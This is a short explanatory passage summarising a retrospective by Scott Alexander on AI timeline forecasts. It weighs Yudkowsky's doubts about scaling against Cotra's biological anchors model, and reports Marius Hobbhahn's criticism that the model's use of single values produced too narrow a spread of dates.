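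Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, and that guess has done badly. Alexander finds that the regular gains from scale have mostly continued, and that no change of approach has been large enough to make Cotra's measurements meaningless. The closest to such a change was a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models calculate for longer before answering. None of this affects Yudkowsky's main claim, that the brain does not show how much compute an unknown method will need.

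Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for dates before 2050, namely that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones. He is probably right that the argument was sound, but its prediction will not have come true until AI arrives. He is more cautious about the anchors, finding it hard to tell whether Cotra's mixture worked as she intended, with the errors at the two ends cancelling out, or whether she was lucky.

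Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed a more practical fault before there was a record to check the forecast against. Cotra used single values instead of ranges for how fast computing prices would fall and methods would improve, so her model produced too narrow a spread of dates. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

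Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander says current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. This is his impression of the debate and is not based on a survey.
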